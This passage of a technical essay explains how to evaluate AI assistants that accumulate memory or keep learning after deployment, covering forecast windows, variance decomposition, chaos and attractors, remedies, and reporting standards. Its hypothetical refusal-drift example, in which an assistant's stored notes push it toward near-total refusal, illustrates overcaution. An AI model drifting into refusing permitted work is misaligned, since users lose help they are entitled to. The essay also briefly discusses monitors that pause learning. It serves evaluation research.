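Changes in use can also make a good forecast fail. In OpenAI's replay study, Williams and colleagues found that the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although system-prompt changes may explain some of this. They chart the median, 75th percentile and maximum variation across categories, excluding GPT-5.4 because its data don't cover a comparable part of its deployment.

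The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations from 11 December to 31 January to predict rates for 12 to 26 March, so the sample was about 6 to 15 weeks old. More recent data would probably have helped, but the best window also depends on how common the failure is.

Suppose a failure rate rises by 3% of its current value each week. A two-week sample is one week old on average, so it is about 3% too low, while a 20-week sample is about 30% too low. The longer sample contains more failures, which reduces the random error:

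| Failures recorded per week | Total error, 2-week sample | Total error, 20-week sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8% | about 30% |
| 1 | about 71% | about 37% |

A recent sample gives a much better estimate of how often the common failure occurs, but a worse estimate for the rare one. To choose how far back to sample, the tester can check which window of older data best predicts the failure rate in the latest week, which is already known.

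Long histories make matching harder because a year of use that ends today began a year ago, and people who join now may begin differently. It is better to choose histories that end recently and check for that difference than to drop the early sessions, which would remove the accumulated state that the tester wants to study.

### Where the variation comes from

A gap between failure rates in testing and deployment may be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between questions from variation between a model's answers to the same question. Testers of accumulated state also have to separate variation between histories from variation between reruns of the same history.

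Suppose a tester runs two histories twice each from the fresh state and gives the four resulting states the same two probes. Each state answers each probe so many times that chance in single replies hardly matters. The failure rates are:

| History | Run | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| A | Second | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| B | First | 12% | 16% | 14% |
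| B | Second | 14% | 18% | 16% |

The two runs of each history have averages 2 points apart, which gives a rerun variance of 2. The history averages are 5% and 15%, with a variance of 50. Each of these averages comes from only two runs, so the tester subtracts half of the rerun variance and gets 49 for histories. The probe averages are 8% and 12%, with a variance of 8. For H histories, R runs of each and P probes, the variance of the overall average is

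49/H + 2/(H × R) + 8/P

With two of each, the variance is 24.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 29, so the standard error is 5.4 percentage points. Doubling the reruns leaves the standard error at 5.4, doubling the probes reduces it to 5.2, and doubling the histories reduces it to 4.1. Two histories are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for 200.

If results vary mostly between histories, the tester should run more users' histories and repeat each one fewer times. If they vary mostly between reruns, the same past can produce quite different assistants, so the tester should run each history many times and use checkpoints to find where the runs diverge. If they vary mostly between probes, the tester needs more probes, in proportions that match real questions. A history may also cause failures on only one probe. The tester should report these cases separately, because an average would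 hide them.

One run per history is not enough for this analysis. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that with a single run per item and wording, the measured variation between wordings includes variation between runs. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) recommends at least 20 to 30 responses in most combinations, but 30 responses would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

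Repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of the tester's own choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting how results change with the temperature, model and scoring method. For an assistant with a memory, the retrieval settings should be included too.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that differences between complete reruns explained only about 1% of the variation in results on reasoning tests, while about a quarter remained unexplained. Those tests did not carry state from one question to the next, so differences between reruns could matter much more for a system that stores its own output.

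### Small differences that grow

Small differences may decide how a history ends. In a chaotic system, the difference between two nearly identical states grows exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ(0) e^(λt)

where δ is the difference and λ is a positive growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. If the difference doubles every session, a difference of one in a million becomes as large as the state itself after about 20 sessions. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 10 sessions.

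Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this plausible for context, memory stores and changing weights, but they don't demonstrate it in a deployed assistant. Randomness in the replies would not rule it out, and users' reactions could make the system more or less stable. Failure rates may still be predictable even when the course of a single history is not.

### Several stable outcomes

An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. A system with several attractors may end up in very different states, and a sample that starts near only one attractor will never show the others.

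Suppose an assistant handles a borderline request by looking up three random notes about past cases and following the majority. If a share s of the notes record refusals, it refuses with probability

3s² − 2s³

Suppose also that each month's notes replace the previous month's. An assistant that starts with 51% refusals will refuse more than 99.9% of the time after 12 months, while one that starts with 49% will refuse less than 0.1% of the time. If all the test histories start at 60%, they will all end in near-total refusal. This example is not chaotic, since states on the same side of 50% end up close together. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a system can have either problem without the other.

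A single example can prove that either problem exists. A history that settles into a new state shows that the system has several attractors. Two nearly identical histories whose states diverge show that it is sensitive to small differences, provided the tester has ruled out random sampling of outputs as the cause. No finite sample can prove that either problem is absent everywhere. If 3,000 independent histories all end well, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1 in 1,000 histories from the same population end badly. This bound doesn't cover histories chosen by an attacker or kinds of use that the sample left out.

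### Proposed remedies

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest four ways to design systems that are easier to evaluate:

- *Contractive updates* make the difference between two states shrink at every step. In the refusal example, suppose half of each decision came from a fixed policy that refuses 80% of the time. Every assistant would then settle at about 88% refusals, wherever it started. The cost is that the assistant adapts less to its user.
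- *Intrinsic objectives* are goals built into the learning process. Rewarding curiosity would help a system reach more kinds of state but make it more sensitive to small differences. Rewarding predictability would steady it, but might trap it in a bad state.
- *Gated adaptation* stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable.
- *Circuit breakers* pause or reverse learning when a monitor finds that behaviour has become unpredictable.

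They present these as promising directions and report no tests. Related parts exist, such as the gate in Titans and OpenAI's monitor that can pause a long run, but their developers built them for other purposes. Apparently no one has tested whether any of the four makes a continually learning assistant easier to evaluate.

### What another evaluator needs to know

To repeat a test, another evaluator needs more than the failure rate and the number of conversations. A report should state:

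- the population, dates and exclusions, the sampling unit, and any weights with the effective sample size;
- the distribution of history lengths, and the share of deployed use beyond the longest history tested;
- who wrote the assistant's side, and the model, instructions and source data behind any simulated users;
- the versions and settings of the model, memory and tools, the contents of each checkpoint, and whether updates continued during probes;
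- the probes, the grading instructions and the grader's measured error rate;
- the numbers of histories, reruns and probes, with the variance from each;
- the result of every check against deployed states, including a comparison of two real samples;
- when the tester fixed the forecast, and every later change to the data or method.

Williams and colleagues publish several of these items, including their sampling dates, exclusions, scoring rule and successive versions of the forecasts. Outsiders still can't rerun the test without the private conversations. A developer could let an independent evaluator run the test inside the company's systems, or publish a set of histories that are simulated or that users consented to share, along with its own pipeline's results on them.
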